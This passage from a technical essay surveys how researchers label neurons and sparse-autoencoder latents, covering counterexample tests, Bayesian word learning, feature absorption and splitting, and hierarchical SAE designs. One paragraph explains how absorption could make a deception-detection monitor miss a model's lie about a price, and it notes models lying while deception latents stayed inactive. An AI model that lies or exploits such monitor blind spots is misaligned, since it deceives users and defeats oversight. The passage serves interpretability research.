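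Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how sentences are arranged in activation space. Each dataset occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. Within a dataset, the sentences furthest in any direction therefore tend to resemble each other, but each dataset has different sentences there. They recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

Activation values also matter when comparing datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked sentences within each dataset, so the top ten from one could have much lower values than the top ten from another. Across all neurons and pairs of datasets, the two ranges of top-ten values overlapped only 38% of the time. If a feature's top pictures are dogs with a value of 8 in one dataset and cats with a value of 0.2 in another, the cat pictures are poor evidence that the feature stands for "mammal".

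### Siblings of the candidate concept

Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024), in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, use a concept's co-hyponyms, which are its siblings under the same parent, as counterexamples. For example, the corgi breed Pembroke is a co-hyponym of the golden retriever. Co-hyponyms break a tie between labels more efficiently than random pictures, few of which will show the animals on which the labels disagree. If a neuron responds only to golden retrievers and all the counterexamples are animals other than dogs, "Pembroke" may score nearly as well as "golden retriever", because the neuron responds to none of the counterexamples. Adding pictures of Pembrokes would show that "Pembroke" is wrong, because the neuron would not respond to them.

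To propose a label, Hoang and colleagues collect the 50 images that most activate a neuron and keep the 36 that are most alike. They arrange these in a grid and ask GPT-4V, a model that accepts images, what the images have in common. To test the label, they ask a language model for a parent of the concept and then for five other children of that parent. The language model also writes captions in pairs, so that one caption contains the concept and the other contains its sibling, and an image generator turns the captions into 50 examples and 50 counterexamples. The score is

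s = (pairs in which the example activates the neuron more) / (all pairs of one example and one counterexample)

Fifty images of each kind make 2,500 pairs. For one neuron in the image model CLIP, the label "nfl team merchandise" scored 0.984 against siblings such as tennis team merchandise.

The method produced an interpretable label for 99 of the first 100 output neurons of an ImageNet classifier, while an earlier method, FALCON, did so for 11. But many of the labels were too broad. The neurons for great white sharks, tiger sharks and hammerheads all received the label "sharks", and the neuron for Komodo dragons received "reptiles".

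The sibling test may not detect this kind of error. Suppose, as before, that a feature has the value 8 on dogs, 3 on other mammals, 1 on other animals and 0 on everything else. Every dog activates it more than any cat, every mammal more than any lizard, and every animal more than any plant, so "dog", "mammal" and "animal" all score 1. All three labels pass because the test only compares each concept with its own siblings.

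If the feature is active only on dogs, the test can detect that "mammal" is too broad, because the feature's value is 0 on both cats and lizards and a tie does not count in the label's favour. If a third of the generated mammals are dogs, as in the running example, "mammal" scores only 1/3. But an image generator prompted for a mammal might produce mostly dogs, which would make the score much higher.

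A better test would therefore include varied members of the concept as well as members of its sibling concepts, and would set the activation threshold in advance. For "mammal", it would include cats, horses and whales, which should activate the feature, and lizards and birds, which should not. If the lizards activated the feature, that would suggest the label is too narrow. If the cats didn't, that would suggest it is too broad.

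The language model also makes mistakes when choosing siblings. When prompted for a parent of "red sedans", it tended to give "cars" rather than sedans of a particular colour, and siblings drawn from "cars" would be too remote. It also gave "rectangles" as a sibling of "lines", although a picture of a rectangle contains lines. Hoang and colleagues reduced these mistakes by including worked examples in the prompt.

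### Minimal pairs

Even well-chosen siblings can differ from the concept in irrelevant ways. Dogs in photographs are often on a lawn or wearing a collar, and cats are more often indoors, so a feature that responds to lawns might appear to distinguish dogs from cats. A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in only one respect, such as a photograph of a dog on a lawn and the same photograph with the dog replaced by a cat. Because the lawn is the same in both photographs, it cannot explain a lower activation on the one with the cat.

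Hoang and colleagues' method described the neuron for the tench, a freshwater fish, as "people holding fish", presumably because many of the pictures that activated it most showed an angler with a catch. Removing the person from one of these pictures would show whether the neuron's activation depends on the person, and replacing the tench with another fish would show whether it depends on the tench.

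Paired captions do not guarantee pictures that differ only in the concept being tested. In Hoang and colleagues' examples, one caption describes a football helmet and another a tennis player in an outfit, so the pictures differ in much more than the sport. Text is easier to control because a researcher can change one word and leave the rest alone. Templeton and colleagues' tests with the misspelling "rihgt" were close to minimal pairs, since they moved the same error from code to ordinary prose.

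### Errors in both directions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, built separate test sets to detect explanations that are too broad and explanations that are too narrow. They interpret an explanation as the claim that a neuron is active on all text that fits the explanation and on no other text. They tested OpenAI's explanations for 300 GPT-2 XL neurons, chosen at random from those OpenAI's method had scored at 0.8 or higher. They counted about 1,700 such neurons, more than the roughly 1,000 in other accounts.

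The first test set checks whether the neuron is active on all text that fits the explanation. For each explanation, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one in a sentence. For "days of the week", these included sentences about Wednesday and Thursday. The second set checks whether the neuron is active only on such text. They searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether it fitted the explanation. They checked the sentences by hand, found that more than 95% were valid, and removed the faulty and ambiguous ones.

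The mean precision was 0.64, so on average 36% of the text that fitted an explanation did not activate the neuron. The mean recall was 0.50, so on average half of the text that activated the neuron did not fit the explanation. Many explanations were therefore too broad in one respect and too narrow in another. For example, the neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on a sentence about Wednesday and one about Philadelphia, but not on one about Thursday. The mean F1 score was 0.56. F1 scores correlated at −0.1 with OpenAI's scores, so among these neurons a higher OpenAI score did not indicate a better explanation.

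One reason for the discrepancy is OpenAI's top-and-random sampling, which included only five random passages for each neuron. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". Five random passages would rarely include "2001", but half the sentences in a test set built from the explanation would.

The second test set improves on a list of siblings because it starts from the neuron's behaviour instead of the label. Nobody choosing counterexamples for "days of the week" would think of Philadelphia. The first set shares a weakness with generated pictures, because a language model asked for 20 members of a concept will probably give typical ones. If it lists mammals such as dogs and horses but no bats or whales, a feature for "four-legged mammal" will pass as a feature for "mammal".

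Huang and colleagues also changed the neurons' values during next-word prediction tasks and found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role their explanations implied.

An informal experiment tested nested concepts on Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. The inputs were 111 sentences such as "The dog is a mammal", each about a different animal. For each animal's name, the experimenters took the automatic labels of the five most active latents in the last layer of the 2-billion-parameter model, 555 labels in all. They searched the labels for keywords and found that most did not mention the animal, its class or animals in general. The label of the most active latent mentioned at least one of these for only 12 of the 111 animals, and the label of the second most active did so for 29.

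The keyword method probably missed some good labels, such as "equine" for a horse, and the experiment covered only one layer of a small model. It also compared each label with one input at a time. Comparing each latent's activity across inputs, using the same recordings, could have tested breadth better. A latent that was active on "dog", "horse" and "whale" but not on "snake" or "robin" would be a good candidate for "mammal", whatever its automatic label.

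### Newer labelling methods

Since 2025, several labelling methods have included checks on inputs other than a feature's strongest examples. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) use a language model's weights to find words with unusually strong connections to a feature. They then run the model on each word and keep only those that activate the feature. This does not require a dataset, so it avoids the problem that a dataset may contain only dogs, but it works only for features that respond to particular words regardless of context. If the words kept for a "mammal" feature were "dog", "horse" and "whale", someone would still have to decide whether the feature stands for "mammal" or "animal".

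For features that depend on context, Golimblevskaia and colleagues take 100 examples from the whole range of activations, giving extra weight to rare, strong ones. Sampling the whole range makes the cats more likely to appear if the feature is weakly active on them. They report that simply showing a language model the highlighted activations often produces vague labels, so they first remove the parts of the text that did not contribute to the activation.

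*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) proposes a similar check for image models. It criticises methods that rely on strongly activating images, arguing that a neuron may have no well-defined function and that its highest activations may not be unusual. Its method constructs inputs from the hypothesised concept and tests whether the neuron responds as expected. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits a description of a language-model neuron into separate activation conditions and repeatedly refines the best-scoring description. A researcher could test separated conditions such as "fires on dogs" and "fires on cats" independently.

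*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* uses a statistical test to compare each neuron's activations on images of the target concept with its activations on other images, and marks the labels for which the difference is not significant. Such a test can reject a label unrelated to the neuron, but it is less suited to choosing between nested labels. A neuron that responds only to dogs will be more active on images of mammals than on other images. With enough images this difference will be significant, so both "dog" and "mammal" will pass.

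These methods make wrong labels easier to find, but inputs built from a label alone still cannot show that the label is too narrow.

### Preferences that a labeller brings

When the inputs fit several labels, people and language models still choose one, partly according to their own preferences. Children face the same problem when they learn words. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, describe a child who hears the word "dog" when a Dalmatian runs past. The word could mean Dalmatians, dogs, mammals or animals, yet children of two or three often guess correctly after a few examples, without being told what the word does not apply to.

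Xu and Tenenbaum explain this with Bayesian inference, in which the probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior probability (how plausible it was before the examples) multiplied by the likelihood of the examples if it is true. Suppose the examples are random draws from the concept. If hypothesis h covers |h| things, the likelihood of n particular examples is

P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

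as long as h covers all of them, and 0 otherwise. This is the size principle. In the full set of 1,000 images, "dog" covers 100 and "animal" covers 600. Four pictures of dogs therefore favour "dog" over "animal" by 6⁴, or 1,296 to 1, and over "mammal" by 3⁴, or 81 to 1. If the word meant "animal", it would be a strange coincidence for all four random examples to be dogs.

The same reasoning does not justify the label "dog" for a feature whose four strongest images are all dogs, because those images are not random draws. If the feature has the value 1.01 on dogs and 1.00 on all other animals, as in the earlier example, its four strongest images will be dogs, just as they would be if it were active only on dogs. The likelihood of getting four dogs is 1 under both hypotheses, so the images favour neither, and the ratio is 1 to 1 instead of 1,296 to 1.

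The ratio would still apply if the feature responded equally to all animals and their order were random. It would also apply if the researcher drew four images at random from all those that activate the feature, because a feature for "animal" would then produce four dogs only about one time in 1,296. Even random draws do not help with the reduced probe set, because the size principle gives all three labels equal likelihoods there.

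People seem to consider how the examples were chosen. In a related experiment, Xu and Tenenbaum compared learners who got three examples from a knowledgeable teacher with learners who found them by guessing. Their model predicts a narrower interpretation when the teacher chooses, since the teacher draws only from the concept. FORRT's database of replications lists one replication in its entry *Word learning as Bayesian inference*. In that study, Lewis and Frank (2016) also found that learners were sensitive to the source of the examples, though the effect was smaller. A labeller who sees only a feature's strongest examples might likewise choose a label more carefully after learning how the researchers selected them.

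Prior probabilities also affect which concept a learner chooses. In 1976, Eleanor Rosch and colleagues described a "basic level" of categories, such as "dog", between narrower ones such as "Dalmatian" and broader ones such as "animal". Basic-level categories are the most useful by many measures. A learner who expects new words to name basic-level categories will choose "dog" after seeing one Dalmatian. Xu and Tenenbaum note that psychologists disagree about whether children have this preference, and that it would make words at other levels harder to learn.

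A preference of this kind can outweigh the size principle when there are few examples. Suppose that 5 of the 100 dogs are Dalmatians and a labeller initially considers "dog" 100 times as likely as "Dalmatian". One Dalmatian favours the narrower label by 20 to 1, so "dog" is still five times as likely. Three Dalmatians favour it by 8,000 to 1, which makes "Dalmatian" 80 times as likely. Spencer, Perone and colleagues report that participants in the experiments behaved similarly. After seeing one Dalmatian with a new name, participants applied the name to all kinds of dogs, but after seeing three they applied it only to Dalmatians.

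Language models that label features may have inherited a preference for basic-level names from human writing. This would explain why Hoang and colleagues' method labelled three different kinds of shark "sharks", but not why it labelled a Komodo dragon "reptiles", which is broader than the basic level. Researchers also influence the level through their instructions. Hoang and colleagues' prompt gives examples of overly abstract answers to avoid. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), which describes neurons in the visual system of monkeys, uses a prompt that asks for concrete visual terms, such as "a glossy, dark spherical form with a bright specular highlight" instead of "an eye". A different prompt could produce "eye" or "body part" for the same neuron and images. Researchers could estimate how much of a label comes from the prompt by repeating the labelling with instructions that ask for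 different levels.

### Where new inputs stop helping

New inputs can separate two labels only if the labels disagree on something the network can receive. A photograph of a perfect model of a dog could have the same pixels as a photograph of a real dog. The label "dog or perfect model of a dog" covers more than "dog", but a network that receives only pixels would then have to give both photographs the same activation. Xu and Tenenbaum mention another hypothesis of this kind, based on Quine's work, that "dog" means undetached dog parts. Any picture that shows a whole dog also shows undetached dog parts, and vice versa.

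Knowing how a network works can rule out some labels that past recordings cannot. Xu and Tenenbaum also list the hypothesis that "dog" applies to dogs first seen before next Monday and to cats first seen afterwards. Recordings made before Monday cannot distinguish this hypothesis from the ordinary meaning of "dog". But a fixed image network that does not receive the date will respond to the same cat picture in the same way on any day, so one test on a cat before Monday is enough to check this label.

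In other cases, inputs that would separate the labels are possible but do not occur in practice. A researcher might edit a photograph to give a dog scales and a lizard's head, but it is unclear whether the result shows a dog or a mammal, so neither label clearly predicts how the feature should respond. Räz points out a related problem with feature visualisation. Optimising an image without restrictions can produce something like an adversarial example (an image with small changes that make a network misclassify it), and the restrictions needed to make the image look natural may introduce artefacts. A feature's response to such an image may be an accident that training never corrected, because nothing like it appeared in the training data.

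Researchers can check whether the network responds to generated pictures of ordinary animals as it does to photographs. Suppose a feature doesn't respond to generated cats. If an output neuron trained to detect cats does respond to them, that is evidence that the feature doesn't stand for "mammal". If the cat neuron doesn't respond either, the problem is probably with the pictures. No comparable check exists for the dog with scales, because nobody knows whether a neuron for mammals should respond to it.

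## Experiments on how feature extraction treats parent and child concepts

When researchers test a feature on new inputs, they take the feature itself as given. This is reasonable for a neuron, because it is part of the network. But the latents of an SAE also depend on choices researchers make when they train it, such as the size of the dictionary. One SAE can have a single latent for all animals while another SAE for the same network has separate latents for dogs, cats and horses, so researchers have different features to label.

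### The training objective

Training adjusts an SAE to make a loss as small as possible. With x̂ for the reconstruction of an activation vector x, and f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on for the latents' strengths, a common version is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. Researchers choose λ, and a higher λ leads to fewer active latents and a larger reconstruction error. The formula has no term for concepts, so training gives a concept its own latent only if that lowers the loss.

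*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a loophole in the penalty on strengths. Doubling the length of a latent's direction and halving its strength leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the penalty. Researchers therefore often fix the length of every direction at 1. Other designs limit the number of active latents instead. For example, a TopK SAE keeps only a set number of the strongest latents for each input.

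Suppose a network has one direction for "animal" and a perpendicular one for what distinguishes dogs from other animals, both of length 1, and represents a dog as their sum. An SAE with a latent for each direction reconstructs the dog exactly with two strengths of 1, totaling 2. An SAE with a single latent of length 1 along the sum can also reconstruct it exactly, with a strength of √2 (about 1.41), because the sum has length √2. The single latent has a lower penalty whether the penalty depends on the sum of the strengths (1.41 against 2) or on the number of active latents (1 against 2).

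### Splitting

A larger dictionary has room for more of these combined directions. It might split an "animal" latent into separate latents for dogs, cats and horses, each of which includes the animal direction. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text characters, that split into three in a larger dictionary. One responded to letters, one to digits and one to encoded ordinary text.

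In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, Google's 2-billion-parameter language model, had one latent that responded to tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another that responded to tokens starting with a capital "L". To detect such splits, they trained a classifier on the single most useful latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. For L, a second latent raised the F1 score by about 0.08, while each further latent added less than 0.01. For N, even the second latent made almost no difference.

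Chanin and colleagues don't consider this kind of splitting a serious problem, because the two latents are easy to find and together cover the concept. "Starts with L" is a good label for the pair but too broad for either latent alone. If a small dictionary has a latent for "animal" and a large one has a latent for "dog", both labels can be right, because they describe different latents.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

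In absorption, the parent latent remains but stops firing on some of the inputs it should cover. An "animal" latent might fire on cats and lizards but not on dogs, because the "dog" latent also supplies the animal direction. Chanin and colleagues prove that this lowers the sparsity penalty when one feature implies another, as "dog" implies "animal".

Let p be the unit vector for the parent and c the perpendicular unit vector that distinguishes the child. An input is p + c if it shows a dog, p if it shows another animal, and 0 if it shows no animal. The number δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the parent's direction the child latent has taken over. The parent latent's strength is the dot product of the input with p − δc, and the child latent's strength is the dot product of the input with c. In the reconstruction, the parent latent contributes its strength times p, and the child latent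 contributes its strength times c + δp.

| Input | Parent latent | Child latent | Reconstruction | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog (p + c) | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c | 2 − δ |
| other animal (p) | 1 | 0 | p | 1 |
| no animal (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reconstruction is exact for every δ, so δ affects the loss only through the penalty. The penalty falls steadily as δ rises and is lowest at δ = 1, when the parent latent does not activate on any dog. In the running example of 1,000 images, 100 show dogs and 500 show other animals. The sum of strengths averages 0.1 × 2 + 0.5 = 0.7 per image without absorption and 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 = 0.6 with full absorption.

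This proof doesn't fix the length of the directions at 1. At full absorption the child latent's direction is c + p, which has length √2, so a strength of 1 is enough to reconstruct a dog. If every direction must have length 1, the strengths for a dog sum to 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). This sum also falls steadily as δ rises, but only from 2 to √2, and the average over the 1,000 images falls from 0.70 to 0.64. The conclusion therefore still holds, but the reduction is smaller.

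The proof compares solutions of one particular form, so it doesn't show that training will find the one with the lowest loss. To test this, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on artificial data made from four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. When one feature (the child) could occur only together with another (the parent), the parent latent stopped activating whenever the child was present, and the child latent's direction became the sum of the two features' directions.

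Small changes to the data made absorption partial. When the parent's strength varied from input to input, the parent latent had a value of 0.22 on a typical input with both features, compared with 1.00 when the child was absent. When the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the parent latent's value on inputs with both features was 0.67. With a threshold of 0.5, the appropriate label would be "parent except child" in the first case and "parent" in the second. Absorption also appeared in a TopK-type SAE, which has no penalty on how strongly latents activate. This type of SAE limits how many latents can be active, so using fewer per concept leaves more for other features.

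### First letters in a language model

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues used a task with a known answer for every token. They gave Gemma 2 2B two solved examples, such as "tartan" starting with T, and asked for the first letter of another word. They trained a linear probe for each letter and looked for the SAE latent most similar to each probe. The latents' F1 scores varied widely between SAEs, but no SAE's latents scored as high as the probes.

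In an SAE with about 16,000 latents for layer 3 of the model (counting from 0), latent 6510 seemed to stand for "starts with S". It had an F1 score of 0.81, equivalent to an IoU of 0.68. It fired on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", although the probe detected its first letter and the model could spell the word.

On that token, latent 1085 fired instead, as it does on other forms of the word "short". Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the main latent's similarity, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. When Chanin and colleagues set it to zero, the model's score for the correct letter fell sharply relative to the other letters, much more than when they removed any other latent. When they repeated the test after removing the part of its direction along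 the probe's, the effect disappeared, so the "short" latent was supplying the information about the first letter.

Chanin and colleagues counted a case as absorption only if no latent for the letter activated, the probe was correct, and one other latent aligned with the probe had by far the largest effect. They found such cases in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in SAEs with fewer active latents. The true rate is probably higher, because the count omits cases where the main latent activates weakly or several latents together replace it. The method also can't detect absorption in the later layers of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the information to another token.

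First letters are convenient to test. Tokens of "short" are a subset of tokens that start with S, so the two concepts are nested, but unlike animal categories, they are related by spelling rather than meaning. The proof applies to any feature that implies another, however the two are related, so it gives a reason to expect absorption among animal categories too. The first-letter experiments don't measure how common absorption is there.

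### A label for the damaged latent

Latent 6510 could be labeled "starts with S" or "starts with S, except 'short' and certain other words". The second label fits the recordings better and would have a higher IoU. This label has the same form as "mammal AND NOT dog" in the compositional explanations that Mu and Andreas introduced.

However, the exceptions describe when the latent fires, not what it adds to the reconstruction, a distinction Chanin and colleagues make in their summary of absorption. The latent's encoder responds to "starts with S" except when the word is "short", while its decoder direction is still the one for "starts with S". A researcher needs to know the exceptions to use the latent as a detector, but can leave them out when describing what it contributes.

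A person describing the language model rather than the SAE also has little reason to mention these exceptions. The model has the information that "short" starts with S and uses it. An SAE with a different dictionary size or penalty could have other exceptions for the same model. This complicates the tests with chosen inputs. If an "animal" latent doesn't fire on a picture of a dog, the label is too broad for the latent, but the network may still represent the dog as an animal in a direction that the "dog" latent has absorbed.

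An alarm that relies on a broad "deception" latent could fail in the same way. If a narrower latent for lying about prices fired instead, the alarm would miss a sales assistant's lie about a price. Absorption is another possible reason why DeLeeuw and colleagues found most deception latents inactive while models lied, although they didn't test for it. Monitoring the narrower latents as well would help only if researchers had found them all. A linear probe avoids this problem because it reads the model's activations directly, but it needs labelled examples of deception, which are hard to obtain.

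### When several children are present

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" for a different outcome, in which child concepts such as "apple", "banana" and "pear" collapse into one shared direction for "fruit". The children lose their separate latents, whereas in Chanin and colleagues' experiments they keep them and the parent latent fails to activate on some examples of the parent concept. A researcher who examined a collapsed dictionary would find a latent for "fruit" but none for "apple", even if the network distinguished the two.

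Zhang and colleagues calculate when this collapse reduces the loss. Let v be the parent's direction and rᵢ the direction that distinguishes child i from its siblings, all perpendicular and of length 1. The direction for child i is v + a·rᵢ, where a is the residual scale, the size of the difference between siblings. If k children are present, the activation is

x = k·v + a·(r₁ + … + r_k)

The loss here is the squared reconstruction error plus λ for each active latent, whatever its strength. With one latent for each child, the SAE reconstructs x exactly using k latents, and the loss is λk. With only a parent latent, it reconstructs k·v and misses the rest, which has squared length a²k, so the loss is λ + a²k. The parent alone is cheaper when

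λ + a²k < λk, that is, when λ > a²k/(k − 1)

Suppose a sentence mentions an apple, a banana and a pear, and a is 0.5. The boundary is then 0.25 × 3/2 = 0.375.

| λ | Loss with three child latents | Loss with the parent latent alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | **0.90** | 1.05 |
| 0.375 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | **1.25** |

The boundary is 0.5 for two children and about 0.28 for ten, and it approaches a², or 0.25, as the number of children grows. If only one child is present, there is no boundary, because the child and parent latents each add a penalty of λ but only the parent latent leaves an error, of a². In this model, "animal" therefore never gives a lower loss than "dog" for a picture of one dog, but it can give a lower loss than the separate child latents for a list of pets. This is consistent with Chanin and colleagues' proof, which concerns a single child and requires exact reconstruction.

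Zhang and colleagues tested the formula on artificial data with 30 combinations of family size and residual scale. They computed both losses for 20,000 samples in each and found the penalty at which the parent alone gave a lower loss for half of the samples with at least two children. This penalty was always within 5.3% of the prediction. But the calculation makes the same assumptions as the formula, so it mainly checks that the formula still works when the number of children varies. Training TopK SAEs is a harder test, and in 12 of 16 combinations the change occurred within one step of the predicted limit on active latents. The four failures all involved families of 16, for which the SAEs kept both a parent latent and latents for the differences between children. The formula doesn't cover such mixed dictionaries.

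The results on a real language model, Pythia-160m, are less clear. Zhang and colleagues took families of concepts from the WordNet database and predicted in advance that members of families with a higher boundary would less often share the same strongest latent. Success required a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but the result was +0.41. A replication on a larger model also failed. Zhang and colleagues traced much of the problem to family size, since members of a small family are more likely to share a latent by chance.

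They then used 50 families to develop another measure, which compares how well the SAE's directions match a family's shared direction with how well they match the directions of its members. With family size held constant, its correlation with the predicted boundary was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. They fixed the method before testing it on new families, where the correlations were −0.61 and −0.91. None of 500 random regroupings of the concepts gave correlations as strong. This supports a connection between the formula and the structure of real dictionaries, but only in one small model and for a measure chosen after the original one had failed. The measure also uses different family directions at the two layers, and the estimated boundary uses the number of members in a family, while the formula depends on how many are present at once.

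Zhang and colleagues also added family directions to the model's activations at layer 6. The parent's direction raised the model's score for the parent category relative to other categories by a median of 0.0523, and the child's direction raised it by the same amount. Random directions had almost no effect. The family's directions therefore affect the model's output, but this experiment can't distinguish the parent's direction from the child's.

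### What training finds in crowded data

Both proofs compare the losses of possible dictionaries, but training may not settle on the one with the lowest loss. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) tested this on artificial data with 256 features in a 64-dimensional space, so the features had to overlap. A varying share of them formed parent-child pairs. For just two nested features, theory predicts that the best dictionary has one latent for the parent and one for the combined direction, as in full absorption.

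None of 200 SAEs recovered all the true features, and none had a latent that merged two of them. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with it. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but most latents were far from any true feature. The median best similarity averaged between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the settings, and the share of latents active at once was 10 to 28 times the share of true features present. Plascencia calls this result a "diffuse phase". Doubling the training time in one setting changed almost nothing. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with a more common method, also failed to recover all the features and merged none, though a third of them had only 128 latents and so could not have recovered all 256 features.

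These results don't contradict the first-letter experiments, in which Chanin and colleagues observed absorption directly. Plascencia's data were crowded, with up to about eight features present at a time, and the SAEs used a basic design without later improvements. The nested children were also rare, appearing in about one input in 1,024. But the results mean that a good reconstruction is not evidence that the latents match the network's own features. A researcher could find that one of the labels "dog" and "animal" fits a latent's activations better than the other, even if the latent lies far from the true directions for both and isn't a feature the network uses.

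### Dictionaries of different sizes

If larger dictionaries converged on a fixed set of features, researchers could find the right level of description by making the dictionary large enough. Leask and colleagues call such a set canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature in it breaks down into smaller ones). They tested two of these properties by comparing SAEs of different sizes.

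"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether smaller SAEs were complete by adding latents to them from larger ones, a method it calls stitching. If the reconstruction improved, the new latent carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. If it got worse, the latent mostly duplicated existing ones and could be swapped in for them instead. The experiments used eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small. To avoid testing every combination, the paper classified a latent as novel if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding the novel latents reduced the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%.

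A larger dictionary therefore adds new features as well as dividing existing ones more finely. But some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in the smaller one and seemed to combine them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can describe every coloured shape with six latents, two of which are active at a time. A larger one can have nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Only one is then active at a time, so the larger dictionary incurs a smaller penalty even though it contains no new information.

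A second SAE, called a meta-SAE, was trained on the directions of 49,152 latents to test whether those latents were atomic. It had 2,304 entries of its own and used about four of them to describe each latent. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given the descriptions of a latent's entries, a language model chose the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The entries also resembled latents from an ordinary SAE of similar size.

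The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the latents' directions, so its descriptions leave out a lot. Researchers also chose its sparsity limit and dictionary size, so its entries aren't necessarily atomic either. The experiment shows that a narrow latent can also be described in terms of broader concepts, but not that the network builds "Einstein" from them. However, 94% of latents had a close match in another SAE of the same size. This suggests that the latents aren't arbitrary once the size is fixed, though SAEs with the same objective could share distortions.

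Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. In their tests, the size that gave the most accurate single latent for classifying text varied across datasets.

### Giraffes and fat giraffes

A thought experiment from an online forum describes a case where every latent's label is accurate but the set of latents is still misleading. A language model represents animals by fifty attributes, such as size, neck length and fatness, and its later layers use only these attributes. An SAE trained on the model's activations has a latent for "giraffe". When researchers enlarge the dictionary, they find a latent for "fat giraffe".

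The sparsity penalty can produce this result. Suppose a giraffe has a strength of 1 on each of the fifty attributes, and the attributes' directions are perpendicular. The strengths of fifty attribute latents would total 50, while a single giraffe latent would need a strength of √50, or about 7.1. A larger dictionary can also include a separate latent for unusually fat giraffes, which incurs a smaller penalty than combining "giraffe" with a correction for fatness.

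The label "giraffe" correctly describes when its latent fires, and it would pass a test on zebras and okapis. If the aim is to describe which inputs produce which activations, it is also reasonable to call the label a correct description of the model, since a giraffe just is an animal with those attributes. But the model in the example would use neck length alone to answer a question about reaching high branches, and the latents for "giraffe" and "fat giraffe" would not reveal this. Choosing between the narrower and the wider label would mean choosing between two groups of animals that the model never treats as units.

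### Dictionaries with built-in levels

Some newer designs are meant to keep broad and narrow latents in one dictionary. A Matryoshka SAE arranges its latents in nested groups and must reconstruct each input separately with each group. If the smallest group has a latent for "animal" but none for "dog", the "animal" latent has to fire on dogs to keep that group's reconstruction error low. This removes much of the advantage of absorption.

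Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, compared several designs on GPT-2 Small, mostly with about 24,600 latents each. Matryoshka SAEs and their own Tree SAE both had less splitting and absorption than ordinary TopK SAEs. The Tree SAE also reconstructed the activations better than the Matryoshka and TopK SAEs. A matching-pursuit SAE, which selects latents one at a time to explain what the previous ones left over, had the best reconstruction but more splitting and absorption than the TopK SAEs.

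Less absorption in this sense can come with a greater risk of collapse in the HiPACE sense. If a Matryoshka SAE's first latent is fixed on the parent, the only remaining choice is whether to add a latent for each child's difference, which adds a penalty of λ and reduces the error by a². Zhang and colleagues conclude that under this assumption the boundary falls to a² for any number of children. In the three-fruit example, it would fall from 0.375 to 0.25.

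A Tree SAE places each lower-level latent under a parent, and the latent can fire only when its parent fires. During training, the method periodically moves inactive children to parents that need more of them. Earlier work had inferred parent-child pairs from activations alone, treating one latent as the parent of another if it was active almost whenever the other was. Cao and colleagues found that this often pairs latents with unrelated meanings. One latent that fired on 20% of tokens, with no recognisable meaning, counted as the parent of many others. Another responded to times such as "today" and "morning", but it counted as the parent of a latent for political words such as "Republican" because it was weakly active whenever that latent fired.

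They therefore added the condition that the parent's direction must help to reconstruct the child's concept. They estimated that concept's direction by training a linear probe to detect when the child latent was active. The condition rejects the political latent but isn't enough on its own. For a latent that responds to "Monday", the probe was slightly closer to a latent for prefixes such as "mon" and "poly" than to the one for times. The prefix latent isn't a parent of the "Monday" latent, because it doesn't cover the occasions when that latent is active.

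Tree SAEs contained far more parent-child pairs that met both conditions than the other designs did. This is partly because of how they are built. A Tree SAE lets a child fire only when its parent fires, and it trains both directions to contribute to the reconstruction. Some of the Tree SAE pairs still failed the test, and Tree SAEs had more latents that never fired than the other designs. But children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so they divided the parent's inputs into different cases.

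Plascencia mentions other designs that also build a hierarchy into the dictionary. One, by Muchane and colleagues, has an explicit hierarchy of meanings. Another, by Luo and colleagues, learns the latents and the links between them together. No one has tested whether any of these designs would recover more of the true features in Plascencia's crowded data.

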